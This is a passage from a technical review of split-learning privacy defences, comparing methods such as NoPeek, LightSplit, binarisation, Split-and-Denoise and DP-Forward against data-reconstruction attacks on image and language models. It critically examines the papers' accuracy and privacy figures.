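| MNIST | 99.6% | 99.4% | 0.003 |

On CIFAR-100, ResSFL raised the error to ten times that of the unprotected system and lowered accuracy by one point. It lowered accuracy by 17 points on faces and gave almost no protection on digits. Cutting the network after one layer instead of two lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 52.3%. ResSFL therefore needs an expert dataset that suits the clients' data, and clients that can run more than one layer.

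### Recent comparisons

*Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization* (2025) gave every defence the same eight-channel bottleneck. The attacker knew the client's layers and trained a large decoder on the full training set. These are the results for new images:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 error (MSE) | FaceScrub accuracy | FaceScrub error (MSE) |
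|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.86% | 0.0014 | 86.69% | 0.0011 |
| Bottleneck only | 90.87% | 0.0041 | 85.12% | 0.0025 |
| NoPeek | 89.52% | 0.0082 | 83.42% | 0.0038 |
| NoPeek and noise | 87.19% | 0.0159 | 82.06% | 0.0052 |
| ResSFL | 89.68% | 0.0240 | 79.60% | 0.0112 |

On CIFAR-10, adding NoPeek to the bottleneck doubled the attacker's reconstruction error and lowered accuracy by another 1.4 points. ResSFL reached almost three times NoPeek's error at about the same accuracy. On face images, ResSFL again protected better than NoPeek but lowered accuracy by 3.8 points more.

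*Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis* (Deng, Lu and Duan, 2025) found that NoPeek reduced leakage, by the paper's own measure, in three networks. In the smallest network, however, the first fully connected layer leaked more than the layer before it. Vepakomma and colleagues had expected fully connected layers to reach a low distance correlation more easily. Both could be true, because a low distance correlation does not necessarily mean little leakage.

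Attacks have also improved. *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) attacked an early layer of ResNet-50 protected by both NoPeek and noise. Its reconstructions reached a PSNR of 27.7 decibels (an error of about 0.0017), compared with 21.9 decibels for an older method.

### Penalties on mutual information

Mutual information avoids one weakness of distance correlation, because relabelling the activations with a reversible table does not lower it. It also has a direct link to reconstruction. *Theoretical Insights* proves that no attacker's average squared error can be lower than

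e^(2H/d) / (2πe),

where d is the number of input values and H is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the input that remains once the attacker has the smashed data. Lowering the mutual information raises H. In practice, nobody can calculate the entropy of all possible images, so the theorem does not give a usable number.

The paper's method adds a little noise to the smashed data and a penalty based on an estimate of its distribution. Combining it with NoPeek raised the CIFAR-10 error from 0.0082 to 0.0093 without reducing accuracy.

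*InfoDecom* replaces mutual information with a simpler penalty on the distance between the activations of randomly paired records. It also removes the strongest low-frequency parts of each picture and adds noise. In its plots, this combination balances privacy and accuracy better than NoPeek, but the penalty contributes little. Removing the penalty raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.3% to 74.5% and lowered the attack's error only from 0.0843 to 0.0835, for pixels scaled from −1 to 1. Raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 60 lowered accuracy by 16 points and increased the error by only 8%.

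*From Prompts to Responses* (2026) applies the idea to language models whose first layers run on the client. Words are discrete, so training cannot directly minimise the mutual information between the words and the smashed data. The method instead penalises an upper bound on the mutual information between the smashed data and the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words. The smashed data depends on the words only through these embeddings, so it cannot contain more information about the words than about the embeddings.

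## Sending fewer numbers: random projection in LightSplit

NoPeek trains the client's layers to reveal less about the input, but the client still sends every activation. LightSplit, which Cihangiroglu and colleagues published in May 2026, compresses each vector of activations to between an eighth and a thirty-second of its size before the client sends it. This reduces traffic and gives an attacker less information. On four image datasets, the method lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 8 percentage points when clients shared their first layers, ran the larger of the two tested parts of the network and held similar mixtures of data. In other settings, accuracy fell by up to 50 points. LightSplit also made reconstructions of the input worse, but not every reported gain is good evidence of privacy.

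### Projecting three numbers onto one

Suppose the cut layer produces a vector z of d activations. Before training, the server fills a matrix of d rows and k columns with random numbers and adjusts the columns so that each has length 1 and all are at right angles to one another. The result, R, stays fixed, and every party knows it. The client sends only the k numbers

Rᵀz,

and the server multiplies them by R to return to full size:

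ẑ = RRᵀz.

The server's layers then run on ẑ, the closest vector to z in the k-dimensional space spanned by the columns of R. The remainder, z − ẑ, is at right angles to every column, so it has no effect on the numbers sent.

With three activations and k = 1, R could be the column (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). For z = (3, 0, 3), the client sends 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. The server lifts this to 3 × (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) = (2, 2, 1), and the difference from z, (1, −2, 2), is lost. The activations (0, 3, 3) and (2, 2, 1) also give 3, so the server cannot tell from that number which activations the client had.

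In this example, the projection keeps half of the squared length of z. For a random R, the average share is k/d, or one eighth at 8 times compression. A classifier can still work because of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984). If k is large enough, a random projection shrinks the distances between all pairs of points by nearly the same factor, so classes that were far apart stay relatively far apart. The client's layers also adapt during training, because the gradients they receive pass through R.

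The privacy that the lost part provides depends on which activations can occur. If the client's layers only ever produced multiples of (3, 0, 3), the number 3 would identify the activation exactly. Activations computed from photographs are also far from arbitrary. Cihangiroglu and colleagues cite a proof that, if a generative model can produce something close to a signal, an attacker can recover that signal from far fewer measurements than it has dimensions.

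The server can also replace the fixed lift (LightSplit-F) with a small trained network (LightSplit-L). This can improve accuracy without revealing more, because the server receives the same k numbers either way.

At 32 times compression, a client training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 sends 128 numbers per picture instead of 4,096, and receives a gradient of the same reduced size. Over 100 epochs, this cuts traffic at the split from 152.6 to 4.8 gigabytes. But LightSplit uses the U-shaped arrangement, in which the server also returns 512 numbers per picture and receives 512 gradients. The projection does not compress these, so total traffic falls by a factor of only about 7.

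In the larger of the two versions Cihangiroglu and colleagues tested, multiplying by R at 8 times compression adds about 30% to the multiplications the client's layers need. They describe the client's extra work as negligible. At this compression, R has 2.1 million entries, 25 times the number of parameters in those layers. The overhead is smaller at higher compression because R has fewer columns.

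### Within-class compaction

The projection discards directions at random, without regard to which ones reveal the picture. LightSplit therefore has an optional penalty, within-class compaction, which pulls together the vectors of records with the same label. The client minimises

L + λ Σ_c (1/|S_c|) Σ_(i∈S_c) ‖Rᵀzᵢ − μ_c‖²,

where L is the task loss, S_c is the set of records in the batch with label c, and μ_c is the average of their projected vectors. Suppose the client would send 3 and 5 for two pictures of cats and 9 for a picture of a dog. The cats' average is 4 and each is 1 away from it, so they contribute 1 to the penalty. The dog is its own average and contributes nothing. Taken to its limit, the penalty would make the client send the same number for every cat, and the server would learn only that the picture shows a cat.

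The reasoning comes from splitting the mutual information between the picture x and the projected vector z̃ into two parts:

I(x; z̃) = I(y; z̃) + I(x; z̃ | y).

The first part is the information in the vector about the label y, which the classifier needs. The second is the information about the picture beyond its label. Compaction is meant to reduce this second part, which only an attacker needs.

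The penalty measures that second part imperfectly. If the client's layers halved all their activations, the penalty would fall to a quarter of its value, but the server could double the numbers and recover the same information. The penalty also ignores any picture that is the only one of its class in the batch. This is common in a batch of 64 from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and so averages fewer than one picture per class.

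Compaction may also weaken label protection, because tight clusters of activations make Liu and Lyu's clustering attack easier. Cihangiroglu and colleagues exclude label leakage and hijacking by a malicious server from the scope of their work.

### Accuracy at three levels of compression

The table shows test accuracy without compaction when all clients share the same first layers, run the larger client part and hold similar mixtures of data. In each pair, the first number is the accuracy with the fixed lift and the second is with the trained lift. GTSRB is a set of photographs of German road signs.

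| Dataset | Unprotected | 8 times | 16 times | 32 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.2% | 83.5% / 83.4% | 82.0% / 84.5% | 82.0% / 82.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5% | 52.8% / 56.5% | 51.9% / 54.6% | 51.3% / 52.5% |
| GTSRB | 98.6% | 96.4% / 95.7% | 94.8% / 95.0% | 93.1% / 92.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.6% | 91.1% / 91.2% | 90.8% / 91.0% | 90.0% / 90.5% |

At 32 times compression, LightSplit keeps more than 95% of the baseline accuracy only on Fashion-MNIST, although according to the abstract it does so in general at up to that level. It keeps about 94% on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. On CIFAR-100, it loses 13.7% of the baseline accuracy (8.2 percentage points) with the fixed lift and 11.7% (6.9 points) with the trained one.

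The client also needs enough layers of its own. When it held one fewer block of ResNet-18, the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 at 8 times compression with the fixed lift rose from 3.7 to 10.5 points.

Accuracy falls much further when each client trains its own first layers. On CIFAR-100, separate layers lower the unprotected accuracy to 47.1%, and compression by 32 times lowers it to 36.4% with the fixed lift and 34.9% with the trained one, relative losses of 23% and 26%. The largest drop is on road signs when clients also hold very different mixtures of signs and the smaller set of layers, where accuracy falls from 80.8% to 39.8% with the fixed lift and 30.8% with the trained one.

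Compaction makes this worse. On CIFAR-10 at 8 times compression, with separate layers and λ = 0.01, accuracy fell by 33% of the baseline with the fixed lift and by 70% with the trained lift. With shared layers and the larger client part, the same penalty reduced accuracy by no more than 8%.

Sharing the layers weakens privacy because every client then has a copy. If one client colludes with the server, the server can run public pictures through the shared layers and train a decoder directly. An attacker is therefore most likely to obtain the client's part of the model in the setting that best preserves accuracy.

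### How the attacks performed

Cihangiroglu and colleagues tested the fixed lift against SDAR, FORA and UnSplit, and gave the attacker R. R is not a secret key, so any protection has to come from the information the projection discards.

For SDAR, they applied the same projection to the attacker's simulator, so the attack was adapted to the defence. These are its SSIM scores on CIFAR-10 at the shallower of two cuts, where it scored 0.832 on unprotected data:

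| Compression | Projection only | With compaction, λ = 0.01 | With compaction, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 0.524 | 0.374 | 0.527 |
| 16 times | 0.465 | 0.344 | 0.106 |
| 32 times | 0.347 | 0.057 | −0.044 |

Projection alone gives the most consistent result, with the score falling at each step. The effect of compaction is erratic. At 8 times compression, λ = 0.01 improved privacy, but λ = 0.1 left SSIM the same as without the penalty. LPIPS improved steadily, from 0.468 to 0.497 and 0.533, but Cihangiroglu and colleagues calculated it on only 20 pictures. In the vanilla arrangement at the same cut and compression, SSIM rose from 0.495 to 0.519 and then fell to 0.081. SDAR trains several networks against one another, which can be unstable, and the results include no repeated runs to show how much of the variation is chance.

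The lowest SDAR scores call for particular caution because the results do not include the accuracy of the attacked models. A model that has learned nothing is useless, even though its activations may be hard to decode. In the UnSplit tests, some digit classifiers trained with λ = 0.1 learned nothing, including one with 10% accuracy at 32 times compression.

On unprotected CIFAR-10 data, FORA's SSIM was −0.42, far below the 0.830 reported in *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*. Cihangiroglu and colleagues attribute the low score to a colour shift and rely instead on LPIPS, which rose from 0.467 without protection to between 0.628 and 0.639 with the projection. Even so, the defence is hard to judge because the attack did so badly on unprotected data.

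They also trained a decoder directly on pairs of private pictures and activations. An ordinary server could not do this, but the test measures more reliably how much information remains:

| Setting | SSIM | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.940 | 28.0 dB | 0.083 |
| 8 times | 0.440 | 17.7 dB | 0.513 |
| 16 times | 0.376 | 16.9 dB | 0.527 |
| 32 times | 0.314 | 16.3 dB | 0.551 |

This is the strongest evidence for LightSplit. At 8 times compression, the decoder's squared error was about 0.017, roughly ten times the unprotected error. But SDAR's reconstructions of unprotected data at a deeper cut were recognisable at a slightly higher error, 0.021, so some pictures may remain recognisable. The claim that LightSplit weakens attacks "up to 7×" appears to come from this decoder's LPIPS, which reached 0.594 with compaction. For the version of FORA that a server could run, the largest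 increase was by a factor of about 1.5.

The UnSplit results are the weakest evidence. At the shallower cut, LightSplit raised the error on the visible part of the image by 27% for MNIST and by 8% or 9% for Fashion-MNIST. The gain was almost the same at every compression level and compaction weight. At the deeper cut, the scores were identical even for models whose accuracy had fallen to 10%. Cihangiroglu and colleagues attribute this plateau to the reduced number of dimensions, but that number varied by a factor of four while the scores hardly changed.

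The sample reconstructions are uniformly black, which suggests a simpler explanation. A blank picture has the same error whatever the client sends, so the scores probably show that the attack stopped working, not how much information the projection removed. An adapted attacker would project its own activations before comparing them with the ones it received, but the appendix describes such a change only for SDAR.

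Cihangiroglu and colleagues state that LightSplit gives no formal privacy guarantee. Known privacy proofs for random projections apply only if noise is added and the client releases each record once, but in training the client sends each record in every epoch. The researchers suggest adding differential privacy where users need a guarantee. If the client clips each number to the same range, sending 128 numbers instead of 4,096 cuts the Laplace noise needed by a factor of 32, but at ε = 1 the noise scale would still be 128 times that range.

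### A learned bottleneck

The client can train its own compressor instead of using a random matrix. Cihangiroglu and colleagues tested a 1 × 1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each position of the image into a smaller number of channels. It kept more accuracy than LightSplit on most datasets, with 83.9% on CIFAR-10 at 32 times compression, but it protected the images less. The SSIM of SDAR's reconstructions stayed between 0.667 and 0.692 at all three compression levels. Training only for the task does not penalize a compressor for preserving the layout of the picture, and a 1 × 1 convolution keeps every position.

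In some tests the bottleneck seemed to leak more than using no defence. FORA's LPIPS fell from 0.467 to 0.383 at 8 times compression, meaning better reconstructions, and UnSplit's error on Fashion-MNIST fell by 7% at 32 times. The FORA result probably reflects its poor attack on unprotected data more than extra leakage, because the directly trained decoder did worse with the bottleneck, its LPIPS rising from 0.083 to 0.122. The bottleneck still leaked far more than LightSplit by that measure.

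### Keeping only the sign

*Binarizing Split Learning for Data Privacy Enhancement and Computation Reduction* (Pham, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) keeps every activation but reduces each to +1 or −1. It also reduces the weights of the client's layers to +1 or −1, while the server's layers keep full precision. Sending 4,096 activations this way takes 512 bytes per picture, the same as the 128 four-byte numbers that LightSplit sends at 32 times compression.

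With one binarised layer on the client, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 83.6%, compared with 83.8% at full precision. On the other three datasets, accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points. Binarising almost the whole network lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 70.5%, so keeping the server layers at full precision matters. The binarised convolution also ran up to 17.5 times as fast on the laptops and phones tested, so this is one of the few protections that reduce the client's work.

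The evidence for privacy is weaker. Pham and colleagues compared the activations with the original pictures and found that binarisation raised the Kullback–Leibler divergence on CIFAR-10 from 0.9 to 2.4, while SSIM stayed at 0.1. Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the distributions of values, which binarisation is bound to change, and the unchanged SSIM suggests that the shapes remained. They did not train a decoder to test what a semi-honest server could reconstruct.

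Hijacking tests on MNIST measured the share of reconstructed digits that a classifier could read correctly. With one layer on the client, binarisation lowered this share from 71% to 10%, although the squared error was 0.7 in both cases. With two layers, the share fell only from 96% to 64%. The deeper client helped the attacker here, perhaps because it gave the server a more flexible network to steer.

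Pham and colleagues also argue, incorrectly, that binarisation is differentially private without added noise, with δ = e^(−ε/2). They reason that a small amount of Laplace noise would usually leave the sign unchanged, so the sign behaves as if it already contained noise. But if two pictures produce different signs, the first picture's output has probability 1 for that picture and 0 for the second. The definition then requires 1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ, so δ has to be 1, which guarantees nothing. Their other proposal, flipping signs at random, can give a real guarantee, but the epsilons for all the activations add up.

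### Fewer bits or fewer values

Quantisation is a milder form of binarisation that rounds each activation to a few levels, such as 4 levels with 2 bits or 16 with 4. Top-k sparsification sends only the k largest activations and their positions. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Communication for Split Learning by Randomized Top-k Sparsification*, compared these methods on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-20, which scored 67.2% without compression. They also tried making the cut layer smaller.

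| Method | About 12% of original size | About 6% | About 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 66.0% (4 bits) | 53.6% (2 bits) | – |
| Top-k | 62.1% | 61.6% | 62.2% |
| Randomised top-k | 66.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Smaller cut layer | 62.9% | 60.4% | 55.5% |

Here, each pick in the randomised version has a 10% probability of selecting a smaller activation during training. Ordinary top-k can leave some activations permanently unused because they never become large enough to be picked and trained. The random picks allow these activations to be trained and grow.

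Randomised top-k lost 2 points of accuracy at about 3% of the original size, much less than LightSplit lost on the same dataset at similar compression. But Zheng and colleagues cut the network at its last layer, where only 128 activations remain and the client has already done nearly all the computation. LightSplit has to compress 4,096 activations from an early layer, which still hold a lot of detail that the server needs.

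The early cut also makes privacy harder to achieve. Zheng and colleagues trained a decoder on vectors that kept only 3 of 128 activations and got blurry pictures with little information about the originals. They plot the errors but don't give the values. Cihangiroglu and colleagues object that top-k reveals which activations are strongest for each input. There are 341,376 ways to choose 3 positions out of 128, so the positions alone could in principle tell apart every picture in CIFAR-100.

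Coarse rounding does not always reduce accuracy as much as it did here. In *Quantized-TinyLLaVA*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used 2 bits per value instead of 16 in a model that answers questions about images. This cut traffic by 87.5%, while performance on five benchmarks stayed at the level of the original. Their method limits values to within three standard deviations of the mean before rounding, so that a few outliers do not push the rounding levels too far apart. It also adds a training penalty that keeps activations close to their rounded values. They report that it resisted reconstruction better than the other compression methods they tried.

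Khan and Michalas describe another variant, in which the client removes the channels that reveal the most about the input. They consider it unsuitable for weak devices because choosing the channels takes a lot of computation.

### Choosing the cut by what leaks

A client can also reduce leakage by running more layers before sending anything. Erdoğan and colleagues call the choice of depth crucial for privacy, but many researchers choose it without privacy in mind. *Data Heterogeneity and Forgotten Labels in Split Federated Learning* (2025) notes that one widely used study arbitrarily chose fairly shallow cuts, such as after the second layer of LeNet or the third of ResNet-18, and that others made similar choices.

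When the client ran 15 layers of ResNet-20 instead of 9, the SDAR attack's SSIM on unprotected data fell from 0.832 to 0.572. At the 9-layer cut, LightSplit with 8 times compression lowered it to 0.524. The deeper cut therefore gave almost as much protection by SSIM, and more by squared error (0.023 against 0.016), without discarding any activations. But it requires the client to hold about four times as many parameters. Using LightSplit at the deeper cut lowered the SSIM further, to 0.360.

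*PrivaDE* (2025), a system for evaluating data before a sale, chooses where to split the model by measuring leakage. It tries to reconstruct images from each candidate layer and accepts the layer if the SSIM is below 0.3, assuming that people can't recognise the picture at that level. The result depends on the attacker used for the test. On unprotected activations in the LightSplit experiments, FORA scored −0.42 and the directly trained decoder scored 0.940, so a test using FORA alone would have accepted those activations as safe.

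## Noise on text representations in language models: Split-and-Denoise and DP-Forward

A hospital that wants to adapt a large language model to its patient notes often cannot run the whole model, and the model's owner may not want to hand it over. Splitting the model between them addresses both problems. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding layer turns each token into a list of numbers, a stack of layers called transformer blocks processes these lists, and an output layer gives a probability for every possible next token.

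In the U-shaped arrangement, the client runs the embedding layer, the first few blocks (the head) and the last few (the tail), while the server runs the blocks in between. This keeps the labels from the server, which matters especially for text because the labels are the input shifted by one token, according to *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*. To generate an answer, the client and server repeat the forward pass for each new token.

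### Why text is hard to hide

An attacker reconstructing text can remove small errors completely by replacing each slightly wrong embedding with the nearest real token, whereas small errors in a reconstructed image remain. LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so 15 bits are enough to identify one, but the client sends 4,096 numbers for each token.

The attacker also often has a close copy of the client's layers. Clients usually start from pretrained weights that are public or belong to the server's owner, and fine-tuning changes them only a little. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on split language models after clients had trained their layers on other data for up to 24,000 steps. The attacks that relied on the original weights worked as well as they had without this training.

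Qin and colleagues score the recovered text with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the original and the recovered text, allowing gaps. The score combines the shares of the two texts that this sequence covers, and a perfect match scores 1. If the original is "the patient takes insulin daily" and the attacker recovers "the patient takes aspirin daily", four of the five words match, so ROUGE-L is 0.8, although the attacker got the most sensitive word wrong.

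They compared several attacks by a semi-honest server:

- SIP (Semi-white-box Forward Inversion Paradigm) runs other text through the pretrained head and trains a small network to recover the tokens from the activations. It then applies this network to the client's smashed data.
- TAG and LAMP use the gradient that the client sends back from its tail. The attacker guesses the labels, computes the gradient they would produce in the pretrained tail and adjusts the guess until the two gradients match. LAMP also reorders tokens to make the text more fluent, but this doesn't help here because the server already knows the order.
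- BiSR (Bidirectional Semi-white-box Reconstruction) starts from SIP's guess, improves it by matching gradients, then adjusts the embeddings until the pretrained head produces activations close to the client's.

The table shows ROUGE-L scores for LLaMA2-7B, with six blocks in the client's head. The first row gives the scores for an attack like SIP but without the pretrained weights.

| Attack | Everyday questions | Computer code | Encyclopedia text |
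|---|---|---|---|
| Inverter without pretrained weights | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| TAG | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| LAMP | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| SIP | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| BiSR | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The pretrained weights raised the score on everyday questions from 0.33 to 0.83. SIP did worst on code because it was trained on news articles. Qin and colleagues had replaced names, dates and other sensitive details in those articles with similar ones, but the attack still recovered most of the real details in the original articles.

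### Split-and-Denoise

*Split-and-Denoise* (Mai, Yan and colleagues, 2023) protects text that a client sends to a trained model. The client runs only the embedding layer, adds noise to the output and sends the result to the server. The server runs the rest of the model and returns one vector that summarises the text. The client then runs a second network, the denoiser, to remove the effect of the noise before using the vector for a task such as classification.

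The privacy guarantee is a distance-based form of differential privacy called d_χ-privacy. For any two token embeddings x and x′ and any output y,

P(M(x) = y) / P(M(x′) = y) ≤ e^(η‖x − x′‖).

Here η replaces ε, and the permitted ratio grows with the distance between the tokens. With η = 50, the ratio is at most about 150 for tokens 0.1 apart, but about 5 × 10²¹ for tokens 1 apart. The guarantee therefore hides a word among others with similar embeddings but does little to hide which group of words it belongs to. The guarantee applies to each token separately, so the exponents add up over a sentence.

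To satisfy the definition, the client adds a noise vector z with density proportional to e^(−η‖z‖). It draws the length of z from a gamma distribution with mean d/η, where d is the number of values per token, and picks a random direction. It then shortens the noisy embedding if it is longer than every real token's embedding.

The server trains the denoiser on public text with artificial noise and gives the client a copy. The denoiser receives the server's output, the noisy embeddings and the exact noise, so it has much more information than the server does. When Mai and colleagues ran a denoiser on the server without access to the noise, classification was usually little better than guessing.

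These are the accuracies on four language tasks. The last row gives the approximate score for always choosing the more common answer in each task's standard validation set.

| Model | η | Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | Same question? (QQP) | Same meaning? (MRPC) | Does one text imply the other? (RTE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | No noise | 75.1% | 72.8% | 74.2% | 61.6% |
| BERT-Base | 100 | 68.8% | 66.7% | 68.9% | 59.2% |
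| T5-Base | No noise | 73% | 72% | 71% | 63% |
| T5-Base | 0.001 | 69% | 66% | 69% | 57% |
| Constant answer | – | 69% | 63% | 68% | 53% |

Mai and colleagues report average relative losses of 4.3% to 5.3% for the three families of models they tested. For BERT, this is about 3 percentage points. But on CoLA and MRPC, the protected models in the table do no better than always giving the same answer. The classifiers had little accuracy to lose because Mai and colleagues did not fine-tune the language models.

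The results at very small η also raise doubts about how much the server contributes. At η = 0.1 and below, the noisy embeddings had almost no correlation with the real ones, yet the area under the curve (AUC) for BERT-Base on QQP was still 0.650, compared with 0.691 at η = 500. With that much noise, the server's output can't have contained much information about the text. The denoiser, a six-layer transformer, can still recover the original embeddings by subtracting the noise from the noisy ones, so it was probably classifying the text mostly on its own. Testing the denoiser without the server would settle this, but the paper does not report such a test.

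To test privacy, Mai and colleagues replaced each noisy embedding with the nearest token. For BERT, this recovered less than 1% of tokens at η = 500 or below. With 768 values per token and η = 500, the formula gives noise with a standard deviation of only about 0.055 in any one direction, so the attack should fail mainly on tokens closer together than about 0.4. Most of BERT's tokens are further apart than that, so the low recovery rate suggests that the experiments may have used more noise than the formula specifies. The attack also searches the whole vocabulary for every token, without using context. If a server only had to choose between two words whose embeddings were a distance of 1 apart, such as two possible diagnoses, it would be right about 82% of the time at η = 50.

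The method took about 0.03 seconds to process a text of 128 tokens with BERT-Base, while the faster of two encrypted systems took 420 seconds. The reported traffic of 0.00014 MB is too low, because 128 tokens with 768 four-byte values each take 0.39 MB. Even the corrected figure is far below the 5.7 GB that the encrypted system needed. Mai and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy still needs to improve on larger models such as OPT-6.7B. They also have not extended the method to text generation, where each wrong token would affect the ones after it.

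### DP-Forward

Du, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *DP-Forward*, protect the whole text instead of each token, during both fine-tuning and later use. The client runs some of the layers on a text X and obtains a matrix f(X) with one row per token. It scales the matrix so that the squares of all its entries add up to C², then sends

f(X) + Z,

where every entry of Z is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 2C/B. Two scaled matrices can differ by at most 2C, which is the sensitivity. B is the solution of

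Φ(B/2 − ε/B) − e^ε · Φ(−B/2 − ε/B) = δ,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. This condition is exact, so it works for ε above 1, where the proof of the textbook formula fails. The general method also allows more noise in some rows or columns than in others, but Du and colleagues got the best accuracy with equal noise everywhere.

The guarantee is ordinary (ε, δ)-differential privacy for any two texts, however different, so at the same ε it is much stronger than a guarantee for single tokens. It doesn't cover the labels unless the client also randomises them. Repeated epochs and updates to the client's layers can add to the privacy loss, as with noise on the heartbeat activations. Du and colleagues note that freezing the client's layers would prevent the leak through updates, but they updated the layers in their experiments to improve accuracy.

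The table shows results for BERT-Base with noise added to its final output and δ = 10⁻⁵. The task in both SST-2 and IMDb is to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

| ε for one text | Highest possible accuracy with two equal classes | SST-2 | IMDb | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 60.2% | 56.8% | 63.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 66.9% | 62.2% | 67.5% |
| 4 | 68% | 77.4% | 70.9% | 76.9% |
| 8 | 80% | 87.4% | 81.1% | 86.5% |
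| No noise | – | 91.8% | 83.8% | 90.2% |

The second column follows from the formula. At best, all positive reviews produce one matrix and all negative reviews produce another, 2C apart. A classifier that draws the line halfway is then right with probability Φ(B/2), and no later processing can improve on that. Both sets of reviews are almost evenly balanced, yet every accuracy on them is above the limit. (The limit does not apply to QQP, where 63% of pairs have the same answer.)

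The experiments most likely used half the required noise. Du and colleagues give a noise variance of about 0.6 at ε = 8 with C = 1, but the formula gives a variance of about 1.4, which is a standard deviation of 1.2. The formula would give a standard deviation of 0.6 if the sensitivity were C instead of 2C. With that much noise, the results labelled ε = 8 would have had an ε of about 19.

Du and colleagues also compare the method with DP-SGD, which adds noise to gradients. To do so, they assume that someone shuffles the noisy texts so that the server cannot tell who sent which. This lowers the reported ε for the same noise. At a shuffled ε of about 8, the results depended heavily on where the client added the noise:

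| Position of the noise | SST-2 | IMDb | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 62.8% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| After the first block | 80.7% | 50.2% | 79.1% |
| After the seventh block | 88.7% | 79.2% | 89.3% |
| Final output | 90.6% | 82.7% | 90.4% |
| Gradients (DP-SGD) | 87.6% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

In split learning, the server usually knows which client sent each message, so the shuffled ε does not describe what the server can learn. For example, adding noise to the final output gave 88.7% accuracy on SST-2 at a shuffled ε of about 1, but by the limit above, that accuracy requires an ε of at least 12 for each text.

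The best accuracy and the best evidence of privacy also come from different versions of the method. In the inversion tests, adding noise to the token embeddings lowered the share of recovered tokens from 100% to between 12% and 25%. But with noise there, the classifier's accuracy was at chance level on IMDb and little better than chance on QQP. With noise on the final output, accuracy was close to normal, but the client had to run all of BERT, leaving the server only the last classification layer.

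### Attackers who adapt to the noise

Qin and colleagues tested similar kinds of noise on LLaMA2-7B, but did not use either method exactly as published. In one test, the client added distance-based noise to the token embeddings and replaced each noisy embedding with the nearest real token. In the other, it added Laplace noise at the cut layer.

Their server trained its inverter on noisy activations, using several sub-networks for different amounts of noise and another to choose between them. When the noise was added at the cut layer, the server also used the activations from three blocks later. The server's blocks in between had learned to remove some of the noise, as they must for the model to work.

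The table compares this inverter with an ordinary one and with the version of BiSR that adds gradient matching. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The strength in the second column is a rescaled ε.

| Noise | Strength setting | Perplexity | ROUGE-L, ordinary SIP | ROUGE-L, adapted SIP | ROUGE-L, adapted SIP and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
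| Embeddings | 0.4 | 32 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Embeddings | 0.1 | 139 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Cut layer | 7 | 32 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Cut layer | 5 | 68 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Cut layer | 4 | 269 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.56 |

A test with ordinary SIP would have made noise at the cut layer look effective, but the adapted attack still recovered more than half of the text by this measure when the noise had made the model useless. Gradient matching avoids the noise because the client adds none to the gradients it sends from its tail. These settings also offer almost no formal protection. For the cut layer, Qin and colleagues divide ε by a clipping threshold of 2,000, so even the strongest setting corresponds to an ε of 8,000.

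### Leakage at the output end

When a client uses a finished model, it sends no gradients, but the server can still try to work out the client's answers. The client's tail computes each new token from activations the server sends it, so the server lacks only the tail's private weights, and it has the pretrained version of those. *From Prompts to Responses* presents an attack called PIDI that exploits this weakness and targets both the prompt and the answer.

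The server runs its own output through the pretrained tail to estimate the answer, and uses SIP, trained on only 50 texts, to estimate the prompt. It then refines the whole sequence in patches of 50 tokens, because adjusting a long text all at once works poorly. The tests used financial, medical and general questions and models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, with the client holding the first four and last four blocks. The study scores recovered text with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that match the original and also runs from 0 to 1.

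Without protection, the average score for prompts and answers was between 0.80 and 0.99 across all models and tasks. These are the results for financial questions with Llama3.2-3B. METEOR measures answer quality by scoring similarity to a reference answer from 0 to 1.

| Protection | Answer quality | Prompt recovered | Answer recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.560 | 0.844 | 0.891 |
| DP-Forward noise | 0.549 | 0.662 | 0.780 |
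| Mutual information penalty only | 0.510 | 0.026 | 0.308 |
| DualGuard | 0.459 | 0.000 | 0.592 |
| ADMI | 0.516 | 0.025 | 0.009 |

DP-Forward preserved answer quality but gave little privacy protection. The study uses a fixed noise scale and reports no ε, so it tests moderate noise, not the formal privacy guarantee.

The study runs on *VFLAIR-LLM*, software by Gu, Fan and colleagues (2025) that supports 18 datasets. They used it to compare five attacks and nine defences. The study also uses their Defence Capability Score, which combines the leakage A with the loss of task performance ΔM:

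1 / (1 + √((A² + ΔM²)/2)).

With privacy and performance weighted equally, DP-Forward scores 0.66 and ADMI 0.97 on the financial questions above. The scale makes weak defences look better than they are, because using no defence would score 0.62. Two methods that randomly replace words scored 0.65 and 0.63, and one that sends only some of the activations scored 0.70.

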